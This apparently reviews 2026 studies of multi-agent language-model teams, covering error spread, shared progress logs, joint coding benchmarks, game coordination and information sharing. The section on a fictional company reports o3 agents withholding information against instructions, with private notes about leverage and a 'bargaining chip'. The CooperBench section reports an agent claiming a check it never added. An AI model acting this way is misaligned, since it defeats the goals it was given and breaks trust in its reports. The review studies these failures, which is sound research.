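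*PACE* offers a simple explanation of why there might be a threshold above which discussion lowers accuracy. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. Discussion then lowers accuracy when the starting accuracy is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, the threshold is two thirds. A group that starts at 80% gains 4 percentage points from corrected answers and loses 8 from right answers that become wrong, so it falls to 76% after one round. Since *a* and *b* depend on the model and the task, 45% can hardly be the right threshold everywhere.

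The claims became more modest between the early preprint and publication. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a January article for Google Research, Kim and Liu (2026) said that their 180 configurations gave the first quantitative scaling principles for agent systems, and that their model picked the best arrangement for 87% of unseen tasks. The journal version covers 260 configurations and describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Its 87% figure is for held-out configurations from the same benchmarks as the rest.

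That difference matters to anyone who wants to use the regression on a new kind of task. The preprint reports that the regression predicts success rates poorly on a benchmark it was not fitted to. Its predictions also favored the hybrid for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on web research, but a team with a leader or a peer-to-peer team did better for each model. The full regression explains 37.3% of the variation in held-out results, while a much simpler one explains 36.0% using only capability, tools and the number of agents.

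### How errors spread

The preprint also reports an error amplification factor for each arrangement, with the single agent set at 1. The factor is 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for peer-to-peer teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for led teams. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* described this as errors compounding up to 17 times faster.

The factor of 17 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed at 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single agents' rate of 53.4%. Led teams failed at 53.7%. In the regression, the amplification factor had no significant effect by itself, but its effect was larger where the single agent already did well. This interaction is the second effect that the published version reports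 as surviving the correction for similar results within a benchmark.

A lead agent that checks the work seems to catch some kinds of error. Single agents omitted a fact they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for led teams. They contradicted themselves in 12.3% to 18.7% of cases, compared with 9.1% for led teams. But more communication channels create new ways to fail. Misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures occurred in 1.8% of cases in led teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams.

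### Roles that add nothing

A team is often one model given several roles. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these roles help when the team and a single agent get the same number of model calls for improving their prompts. The team had a planner that set subgoals, an executor that acted, and a critic that stepped in when progress stalled. All three ran on the same 7-billion-parameter model. A program repeatedly rewrote the prompts and kept the versions that did better.

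On 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, better prompts raised the single agent's success rate from 65.7% to 75.4%. The team reached 76.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and made 32.2 calls per task compared with the single agent's 18.0. The program had left the planner's and critic's prompts empty. The planner still sent 537 default messages and the critic 163, but none changed the executor's decisions. When the team got two to three times as many calls for its search, it tied with the single agent at 73.9%. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, the team scored lower, though not significantly.

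This result comes from only one small model, and a stronger one might write better advice to itself. But the result fits Anthropic's experience with larger models. *Building multi-agent systems* describes an Anthropic test in which a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. It advises developers to divide work by the information each part needs, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. A separate agent can still usefully check the code, because it can run the tests without knowing how the code was written.

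### Designs that did win

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared six published team designs with one agent, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Their framework, BenchAgent, gave the teams and the single agent the same tools and scoring. They ran 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks three times. They also ran GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, files and other tools, once with GPT-4.1 and again with Qwen3-32B.

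| Arrangement | Ten benchmarks | Tokens per task | GAIA, GPT-4.1 | GAIA, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,700 | 37.6% | 30.9% |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 | 36.4% | 24.2% |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 | 38.2% | 19.4% |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 | 37.0% | 17.6% |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 | 46.7% | 26.1% |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 | 39.4% | 25.5% |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 | 35.8% | 18.8% |

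EvoAgent, which rewrites its agents' instructions as it goes, beat the single agent in all three runs. It also used 27% more tokens, and no single agent was tested with a vote over its own answers to show what else those tokens could have achieved. Nearly two thirds of EvoAgent's net gain came from BBH, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. ChatEval and LLM-Debate lost despite using more tokens than the single agent, which is clear evidence against them on this mix of tasks. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen also lost, but they used at most half as many tokens as the single agent and might have done better with an equal budget.

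The averages also combine very different results from individual benchmarks. ChatEval scored 22 points above the single agent on following detailed instructions, but got only 4.4% on competition mathematics, where the single agent got 48.9%. In 371 school mathematics problems from one run, its discussions changed the first expert's correct answer to a wrong one 36 times and corrected a wrong answer only 6 times.

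On GAIA with GPT-4.1, Jarvis answered 77 questions correctly and the single agent answered 62. Jarvis is a team that plans the work, assigns and carries out each part, and then writes up the answer. It used 28% fewer tokens than the single agent, which makes the win more convincing, but the result comes from a single run. With Qwen3-32B, every team did worse than the single agent.

A workflow in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, got the best GAIA result. The workflow created agents and assigned their roles as it ran. It also used GPT-4.1, and it answered 110 questions correctly (66.7%) with about 53,000 tokens per question, compared with about 460,000 for the ordinary single agent. On the hardest questions, it got 18 of 26 right, while the single agent got 5.

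This is a striking result for teams designed on the spot, but it does not show that having several agents caused the gap. Claude Code is a different program with its own limits and its own way of grouping tasks, and the program around the model could account for much of a gap this size. Fu and colleagues present the result only as an observation. A fair test would also run a single agent inside Claude Code.

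### Paying for speed or quality

Defenders of teams can reply that few users care about token counts. Someone waiting for an app may pay three times as much to have it sooner, and a company may pay more for a small improvement in quality. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) measured score, cost and time together, using much newer models. GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications from written specifications, both alone and as a lead agent with up to five helpers at once. Other agents then tested the apps by clicking through them. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons.

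| Model and effort | Arrangement | Score | Cost per app | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | Single agent | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min |
| Sol, medium | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
| Sol, maximum | Single agent | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min |
| Sol, maximum | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |
| Opus, medium | Single agent | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 min |
| Opus, medium | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 min |
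| Opus, maximum | Single agent | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 min |
| Opus, maximum | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 min |

Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only Sol's gain of 7.3 points at medium effort was statistically significant. That gain is an exception to the 45% rule, since the single agent had already scored 77.6%. Each setup was run only once.

Sol's results support the defenders' reply. At medium effort, the team scored higher than the single agent in slightly less time. A single agent at maximum effort scored higher still, but it cost 1.6 times as much as the medium-effort team and took three times as long, so the team is a sensible choice for someone in a hurry. Switching models would have helped more, though. A single Opus agent at medium effort outscored Sol's maximum-effort team in less time and for less than half the price.

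Teams did not save time with Opus. Its lead agent usually began by writing an agreement on how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers one group after another, which meant much of the work was not done in parallel. Sol's lead agent divided the app among helpers within the first few minutes. At maximum effort, the Opus team had the highest score in the test, but its 3.4-point lead over the single agent could be due to chance, and it cost nearly $100 more per app.

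Most of the extra money went on rereading. Each helper has its own context, containing the specification and its work so far, and the program resends all of it to the model at every call. At maximum effort, Opus's helpers read a median of 224 million stored tokens per app, compared with 55 million for the single agent. According to Anthropic's guide, teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks and often take longer overall, and the main benefit of working in parallel is thoroughness.

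*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that teams building web applications use more tokens in total as they grow, although tokens per agent are lowest at about eight agents. The user pays for the total, so the per-agent figure can make larger teams look more economical than they are.

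## Does sharing progress beat working apart on a common goal?

Each agent on a team can attempt the whole task and tell the others what has worked so far, instead of splitting the task or arguing about an answer. The strongest evidence that communication helps comes from such teams. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave these teams long, difficult problems and compared each team with the best of the same number of agents working apart.

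### Claimed slots and a shared log

The agents on each of these teams run on the same model, receive the same instructions and can open the same files. None is in charge. Each agent first claims a numbered slot by creating a folder with that number. The file system lets only one agent create each folder, so no two agents can hold the same slot. The agent then writes down the approach it plans to take, and must pick another if an agent in a lower slot has already chosen that one.

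As they work, the agents add scores, findings and failures to shared logs. Each agent is instructed to keep its own approach unless another agent's has clearly beaten it on a measured and reproduced result, its own is stuck, or time is running out. An agent that switches should still keep one real difference, such as a different setting. After three attempts in a row without improvement, it should change to a fundamentally different method. The surrounding program enforces only the slots, so the agents may or may not follow these instructions.

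### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of grid games that come without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and how to win, and what it learns on one level helps on the next. Park and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play the 25 public games. They ran 64 trials per game for single agents and 20 per game for each team size. Each agent played its own copy of the game with its own limit on actions. A team solved a game if any member cleared every level.

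| Agents | Communicating team | Best of as many independent agents | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

Most of the gain comes from two games. Teams of five solved LP85 in 65% of trials, although no single agent solved it in 64 attempts. They solved FT09 every time, while the best of five independent agents solved it 39.9% of the time. On the other 23 games, the averages are about 1.5% for the teams and 0.7% for the independent agents. Communication also helped on games that nobody finished. Teams of five got further on average than the best of five independent agents in 18 of the 25 games, and where they did worse, they trailed by at most 0.85 of a level.

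The figure of 33 agents is uncertain because it rests on few successes. Single agents solved FT09 in 6 of their 64 trials, two other games once each, and none of the rest. Those two games supply about half of the score that Park and colleagues calculate for a pool of 33, so one success more or less would have changed the figure a lot. The pool also reaches 8% by solving a different mix of games, since it never solves LP85.

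Every agent had the same allowance of actions, but by the end the teams had written nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. The extra tokens don't explain the teams' whole lead, because matching a team of five would take 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. But independent agents were ahead until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. In a separate test on LP85 and another game, a team of five that had to share one agent's usual allowance of actions did worse than a single agent.

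Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve these games easily. A team adds little when each member can already succeed alone, so the advantage probably applies to tasks slightly too hard for a single agent using the models of the time.

### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

In another test, agents wrote a program that packs irregular shapes made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the share of the rectangle that the shapes fill, averaged over 70 hidden cases. The best previously published score was 0.894. In three hours, the best of 20 teams of three Sonnet 4.6 agents reached 0.945, and the best of 60 single agents reached 0.883. Both groups had the same total agent-hours.

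Over 72 hours, the best of two teams of four beat the best of 12 single agents, by 0.922 to 0.893 with Claude Opus 4.6 and by 0.910 to 0.891 with Sonnet 4.6. The single agents had more total agent-hours this time. Park and colleagues report only the best run on each side, which suits a search for record scores but doesn't show how a typical team did. Some of the other three-hour teams considered the method that made the difference but couldn't get it to run fast enough.

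The logs of the record run show how the agents built on each other's work. One agent noticed that its packings left enclosed gaps and proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied squares. Its version was slow, and the score barely moved for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the description in the log, without reading the first agent's code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece. This took the score past 0.90. A third agent extended the rule to count contact with the walls of the box, and further refinements brought the score to 0.945.

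The last of these tasks was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. After 96 hours, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written a 1,957-byte program, while the best of four independent agents had written one of 3,160 bytes. The independent agents had led for about the first hour. The best human solution Park and colleagues knew of was 2,461 bytes, though they had produced it themselves by compressing an open-source model.

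Near the end, one agent's program had fallen behind at 1,993 bytes, while the team's best was 1,970. The agent combined its program with the final layer of another agent's, which it would not have had if it were working alone, and got 1,959 bytes. The other agent then rearranged the result to save two more bytes.

### Progress that a verifier can confirm

Park and colleagues explain these gains by what they call verified progress sharing. Suppose a task requires two discoveries in order. Agent A needs one hour for the first and five for the second, while agent B needs four hours and then two. Either would take six hours alone. If they share, A makes the first discovery after one hour and B makes the second two hours later, so they finish in three. If X<sub>ij</sub> is the time that agent *i* needs for stage *j*, then

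time apart = min<sub>i</sub> (Σ<sub>j</sub> X<sub>ij</sub>)

time as a team = Σ<sub>j</sub> (min<sub>i</sub> X<sub>ij</sub>)

Sharing progress helps because a different agent can be the quick one at each stage, whereas without sharing a single agent has to be quick at all of them. Sharing makes no difference when there is only one stage, and its advantage grows with the number of stages. Suppose there are ten stages, each taking an agent an hour on average, and an agent's chance of finishing a stage in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already searched. Five agents that share progress finish within five hours more than 99.9% of the time. If they work apart, the chance that at least one of them finishes in that time is only about 15%.

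This model assumes that a verifier confirms each discovery, that other agents can adopt it without losing time, and that they then keep searching independently. The half hour lost in the packing run shows that adopting an idea can take a lot of time. If all five agents follow the same idea at every stage, they search no faster than one.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, tests what happens when agents can't reliably check their progress. The official tests run only after the agents have stopped, and the checks available during the work can be incomplete. For example, one task asks for the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, but the available check confirms only that a number is an eigenvalue. Single Sonnet 4.6 agents succeeded 52.5% of the time, teams of two 60.7%, and the better of two independent agents 62.4%.

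The last two figures are about equal, given that the teams were run only twice. The comparison also favours the independent agents, because they are scored on the better of their two finished attempts, as measured by the official tests, while the team submits only one. A user without such tests couldn't use them to pick the better attempt and might prefer the team.

### Several small teams or one large one

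*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of Qwen3.8-27B agents with agents working independently. The 12 tasks could all be scored by a program and included machine learning, formal proofs and fast code for graphics chips. Each agent worked for 12 hours. Team members shared a forum and had no assigned roles. A team of ten scored 10% higher on average than the best of ten independent agents.

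With 100 agents, the best arrangement was usually ten separate teams of ten. The best of these teams beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, by 27% on average. The average gain falls to about 12% without one task, formalising a mathematical proof, on which the teams scored nearly three times as high.

Wang and colleagues also ran single teams of up to 100 agents on four of the tasks. Ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 on all four, by 8% to 30%. On two of them, the team of 100 even did worse than the best of 100 independent agents. Their explanation starts from a standard result about the best of *N* normally distributed scores:

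expected best = μ + σ × a<sub>N</sub>

Here μ is the average score of one attempt, σ is its standard deviation, and a<sub>N</sub> grows slowly with the number of attempts, from 0 for one attempt to about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred. On one machine-learning task, a single agent scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula predicts a best score of 81.7 from a hundred agents working alone. A team of ten scored 79.0 on average with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should reach 92.1. One team of 100 counts as a single attempt, so a<sub>N</sub> is zero and the team does better only if its average score is higher than the predicted best of ten smaller teams.

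The average score fell when teams grew from 64 to 100 agents, possibly because the agents copied each other too readily. In one smaller team, six of eight agents resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. But Wang and colleagues ran each of the large team sizes only one to five times. The forum's index also showed agents only new and unread posts, so a better forum might let teams grow larger before scores fall.

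They also tried making one agent the manager of each team of ten. On three tasks, these teams did worse than both the teams without a manager and the independent agents. The other members could not message each other and had to wait for the manager's instructions, so the result is stronger evidence against this design than against managers in general.

Communication may also matter less than periodically restarting agents from their best solution. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and found that single agents, independent agents and communicating teams all stopped improving as their histories grew. The agents made smaller and smaller edits and reasoned less before each one. When the researchers periodically erased everything but the best solution so far and restarted all four members of a team from it, these teams got the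 best result on all four tasks, averaging 10% above four independent agents on the same budget.

However, those independent agents never had their memories cleared. Tan and colleagues did clear both groups' memories on one task, a programming contest. The team improved by 9.2% and the independent agents by 7.0%, but the independent agents had started from a higher score and still finished slightly ahead, at about 1.05 million points compared with 1.04 million. Communication had also given mixed results before any clearing, with the team 13% ahead of the independent agents on one task and slightly behind on the contest.

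### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic's search for software flaws in 15 open-source projects also gave agents a common goal and a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings instead of receiving an automatic score, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, the communicating agents found 266 flaws and the independent ones found 21. With Claude Opus 4.8, the communicating agents found only 41.

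Only 12 flaws appear on both of Mythos Preview's lists, so the communicating agents missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside the directories where the independent agents had to look. Since the cost per flaw inside those directories was about equal, the communicating agents did better mostly because they could search wherever they expected to find flaws. A fairer test of communication would also let the independent agents choose where to look.

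Sharing may also help less in this kind of search because finding one flaw usually doesn't help an agent find the next. The agents could usefully share techniques instead. They built tools for themselves and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such specialisation to beat uncoordinated searching in future.

### Two programmers, one codebase

When agents write parts of the same program, one agent's change can break another's, whereas an agent that misses a flaw does no damage to another agent's findings. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 pairs of features for open-source software. The features in each pair were compatible, but usually required changes to the same parts of the code. Two agents exchanged messages while each added one feature to its own copy of the code. A program then merged the two copies and ran the tests for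 both features.

Two agents splitting the work succeeded about 30% less often on average than one agent adding both features. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pairs completed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the single agent's rate. The other models tested were MiniMax-M2 and two small Qwen3 models.

Splitting the work did not have to lower success this much. In the later conference version, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human programmers completed nine out of ten tasks under the same conditions, compared with three out of ten for agents. They also found that even on pairs of features that the agents could each build separately, the best models failed about half the time when they worked together.

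Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, and merge conflicts became less common with most of the models. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent sent a plan in its first message, compared with 51.5% of the others. They were also less common when messages named specific files and line numbers. But the pairs completed no more tasks with messages than without them, and some spent up to a fifth of their steps writing them.

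The agents had agreed on where to write, but often not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines between them successfully but never discussed the values that their code had to use, and the merged program failed. Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures and assigned each a main cause:

- **Wrong expectations (42%):** an agent heard what the other was doing but carried on as if it weren't happening. For example, one agent knew where the other would add a function and still wrote its own code as if that function would not exist.
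- **Broken commitments (32%):** an agent didn't do what it had promised. One reported that it had added a check at certain lines, but the check was missing from the merged code. The other agent couldn't have known, because it had no access to that copy.
- **Poor communication (26%):** agents left questions unanswered or did not pass on something the other needed. One asked which of two approaches the other preferred, got no reply, and both carried on with their own assumptions.

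Larger groups did even worse. On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

### What newer coding models do

The gap is smaller with a newer model and better tools. CooperBench (2026), a later set of results from the same project, compares three arrangements of GPT-5.5 agents. In one, two peer agents could fetch each other's code through version control, and in another, a lead agent merged both features.

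| Arrangement | Completed both features | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two peers | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Lead agent and one member | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

Nearly a third of the pairs of peers handed in two identical versions of the code, because the agents had copied each other until only one of the two features was left. The lead agent helped mainly by producing one combined version and testing it, which took about two minutes after the other member had finished. The project did not record token use, so the five-point advantage of teams with a lead over the single agent may partly reflect more computation.

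Agents may do better taking turns than working at the same time. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) describes a small trial in which a second GPT-5.5 agent started from the first one's finished code. On 14 closely linked pairs of features, the agents completed 5 tasks this way, the same as a single agent, but only 2 when they split the work and ran in parallel. When the first agent also left a test that the second had to keep passing, they completed 8. But on 14 other pairs, where the second agent had not been breaking the first one's feature, adding the test lowered the number of completed tasks from 9 to 8.

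Claude Opus 4.6 loses more from splitting the work. On 47 pairs of features, ordinary peers completed 13 and a single agent completed 26. *Relic* (2026) presents a system for organising agents that raised the peers' result to 28, more than double their original score but only two more than the single agent's.

### Building a game with up to 80 agents

Anthropic also gave groups of 10 to 80 agents a forum, a shared codebase and 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. It measured how many of their proposed changes ended up in the main version of the game, and how much they worked on the same files, which it called code sharing. Code sharing is close to zero when an agent only touches files it wrote itself.

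| Model | Proposed changes merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Agents edited the same files, often in conflict |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and those running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but both groups abandoned most of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by mostly working on their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got a high proportion of their changes merged.

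Anthropic tried giving the agents set roles or appointing one as chief executive, but neither made much difference. All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds, and their controls were hard to understand. A high rate of merged changes therefore shows that the agents could combine their work, but not that the resulting game was good. Anthropic did not report an attempt at the same game by one agent working alone, so the experiment compares models but doesn't show whether working as a group helped.

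### When no agent can do every job

The programming tasks above would all have been possible for one agent. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, instead gave between 3 and 20 agents different skills, equipment and starting places in an online role-playing game. To forge swords, for example, miners have to dig up ore and coal, a smelter has to turn them into iron bars, and smiths have to make the weapons. The agents see only their own surroundings and coordinate by chat. These are the results on 100 tasks:

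| Model | Success | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 7.5 |

Sending more messages was not associated with more success, though comparing four models of different ability can't show how many messages would be best. GPT-5 Mini spent 26% of its actions on chat in the tasks it failed. DeepSeek's agents usually sent no message before the fifth round, by which time the others had been coordinating for several rounds. Shu and colleagues found that out-of-date or redundant information was the most common type of error in Gemini's messages, making up 38% of the errors. For example, one agent asked whether another had the sticks for a staff that it had already finished.

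Communication clearly helped Gemini 3 Flash. Without it, the team succeeded in 22.9% of tasks. That figure can't come from 100 tasks, but it matches a smaller set of 35 on which the ordinary team, whose agents could message each other, scored 54.3%. Messages therefore seem to have raised the number of successes from 8 to 19. When one agent could read every message and direct the others, the team succeeded in 60% of tasks, or about two more.

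A single agent with the whole team's skills and items succeeded in 28.6% of tasks. The team's advantage over this agent is less convincing because each agent takes one action per round, so a team of ten gets ten times as many actions before the rounds run out.

Shu and colleagues also traced which actions contributed to each success. They report that fewer than a third of actions did, even with Gemini, but they count every action in a failed task as wasted. In the tasks Gemini's teams completed, about 61% of actions contributed, so the low overall figure mostly reflects the teams failing nearly half the time.

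Newer models also need more than skill at the individual jobs to work well together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) places teams in a survival game where they explore, craft, trade and fight. GPT-5.4 did well on the basic tasks but much worse on those that needed coordination. On the hardest coordination setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to agents that had trained on the game for a billion steps. Communication contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did.

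Teams can also reach the goal while coordinating badly. Collab-Overcooked is a cooking game in which two agents with different roles have to talk to prepare a dish. *Beyond Task Success* adds kitchens where either agent could do the whole job, so working together helps only if it saves effort. Across three model families, the teams often finished the dish but repeated work and left requests unanswered or answered them late. Prompting the agents to think about what their partner knew and intended improved some measures of coordination, but not reliably.

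## Do agents tell each other what the others need to know?

In some of the failed CooperBench runs, an agent never passed on something its partner needed, and the records don't always show why. An agent may be unable to share a fact because it doesn't work out who needs it, or because nobody asks for it properly. An agent may also withhold a fact, which means that another agent has asked for it and the first agent could send it but doesn't. Either way, the team lacks the fact, but the remedies may differ.

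### A company where helping is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to remove every reason for agents to withhold information. Ten copies of one model work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and department budgets, and each agent starts with a different set. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces.

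On its turn, an agent can request pieces of information, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. A public directory shows which agent holds each piece. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. Sending a piece neither earns nor costs money, and the sender keeps its copy. Every agent has instructions to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue.

Under the best policy, every agent spends one round requesting all the pieces it lacks and answering every request, then submits its two tasks in the next round and gets two more. Each cycle takes two rounds, so ten agents can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program following this policy averaged 204 because pieces spread and some later tasks needed no requests. Yadav and colleagues score each model as a share of that average.

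The eight models, all from 2025, scored between 6% and 79%. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Scores had almost no correlation with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers (*r* = 0.16). With only eight models, the true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative. The data support the claim that capability doesn't guarantee cooperation more strongly than the title's suggestion that capability reduces cooperation.

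### Separating inability from withholding

To find the cause of the low scores, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program requested every missing piece from every agent that held it, and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to make requests and submit tasks. These are the scores as a share of the optimum:

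| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

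Gemini 2.5 Flash agents readily sent information but were bad at getting the information they needed. The o3 agents were good at getting information but bad at sending it. They did nearly everything right when a program answered for their colleagues, but got very little done when they had to answer each other. GPT-4.1-mini agents were bad at both.

Under automated requests, most of the shortfall comes from pieces of information that arrived late or never. Yadav and colleagues attribute any shortfall to agents that withheld, delayed or altered information, but agents also failed to submit some of their own tasks when they had all the pieces. Of these ready tasks, o3 submitted only 43%, o3-mini 61% and GPT-5-mini 71%. Submitting all of them would have raised scores only to about 36% for o3, 28% for o3-mini and 26% for GPT-5-mini.

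With nothing automated, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and reached half of the optimum. When a program made the requests for it, its score unexpectedly fell by two thirds. The program asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, which may have given o3-mini more messages than it could handle.

The agents also wrote private notes before acting, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting their own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1% of o3-mini's, and none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the setting had no market. o3's notes were consistent with its behaviour, though a model's notes may rationalise a choice rather than cause it.

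*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* says in its plain-language summary that many of the models "refused" to help. The evidence for deliberate withholding is strong for o3, weaker for GPT-5-mini, and close to absent for o3-mini.

### A protocol or a small reward

Yadav and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was a protocol that added explicit instructions to request everything the agent needed, send what others requested, and submit a task as soon as it had the pieces. The other was a reward of $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, paid to the sender for each piece it truthfully shared.

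| Model | No remedy | Protocol | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 10% | 7% |

They recommend protocols for models that can't carry out the task and rewards for models that withhold information. The results for o3 fit this well, since the reward nearly tripled its output and the protocol had a smaller effect. The results for the other models fit less well. GPT-5-mini appeared to withhold information in the automated tests, but the protocol helped it more than the reward did. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini were the worst at getting what they needed, and the protocol raised their scores by only a few points.

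One difficulty is that the protocol addresses both problems, because one of its three lines tells agents to send what others request. A reward can also act as an instruction, because it makes clear that the designer wants agents to send information. A developer whose agents aren't sharing might reasonably try the protocol first, since it is only three lines long and helped every model at least slightly.

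### Two halves of a puzzle

Agents in the company had to request specific pieces of information, but in *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) two agents were free to decide what to send. Alice knows only the order of some shapes, Bob knows only the colour of each shape, and both must end up with the full arrangement. With five shapes, each agent on its own has 120 possibilities to choose from. If each sends everything it knows, they can finish in two turns.

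GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 usually told their partners what they needed to know. In the later published version, Cadet and colleagues report that pairs of GPT-5 agents solved 29 of 30 puzzles with 20 shapes within two turns. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B generally sent all their information when there were three or five shapes, but only parts of it when there were ten or 20. With 20 shapes, one Claude 3.5 agent asked its partner only about "the first few". Claude 3.5 pairs solved 80% of puzzles this size, and Llama pairs solved none.

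GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to ask for or send one item at a time, and its pairs solved no puzzles. In the earlier version, a single GPT-3.5 Turbo agent with both halves solved every five-shape puzzle, so the puzzle was not too hard. Messages between paired GPT-3.5 Turbo agents averaged about 8 tokens, compared with 59 to 70 for GPT-5. Shorter messages require more turns, and each turn is another chance for a mistake. Claude 3.5 agents working on large puzzles began putting wrong facts into their questions and then ignoring parts of each other's messages.

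Cadet and colleagues also varied the feedback that agents got after each turn. These are the shares of 30 five-shape puzzles that pairs solved in the published version:

| Model | No feedback | Told which of its own positions are wrong | Also told which of its partner's are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 100% | 97% |
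| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 100% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 63% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20% | 57% | 23% |

Feedback on an agent's own answer helped the pairs that had room to improve. Also telling agents about their partner's errors often cancelled the gain or left pairs doing worse than with no feedback, perhaps because agents tried to correct a partner's answer they could not see. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, because results differed between versions of the paper. When agents learned only whether each half was solved, GPT-4o pairs succeeded 80% of the time in the earlier version and 40% in the published one, which allowed more turns.

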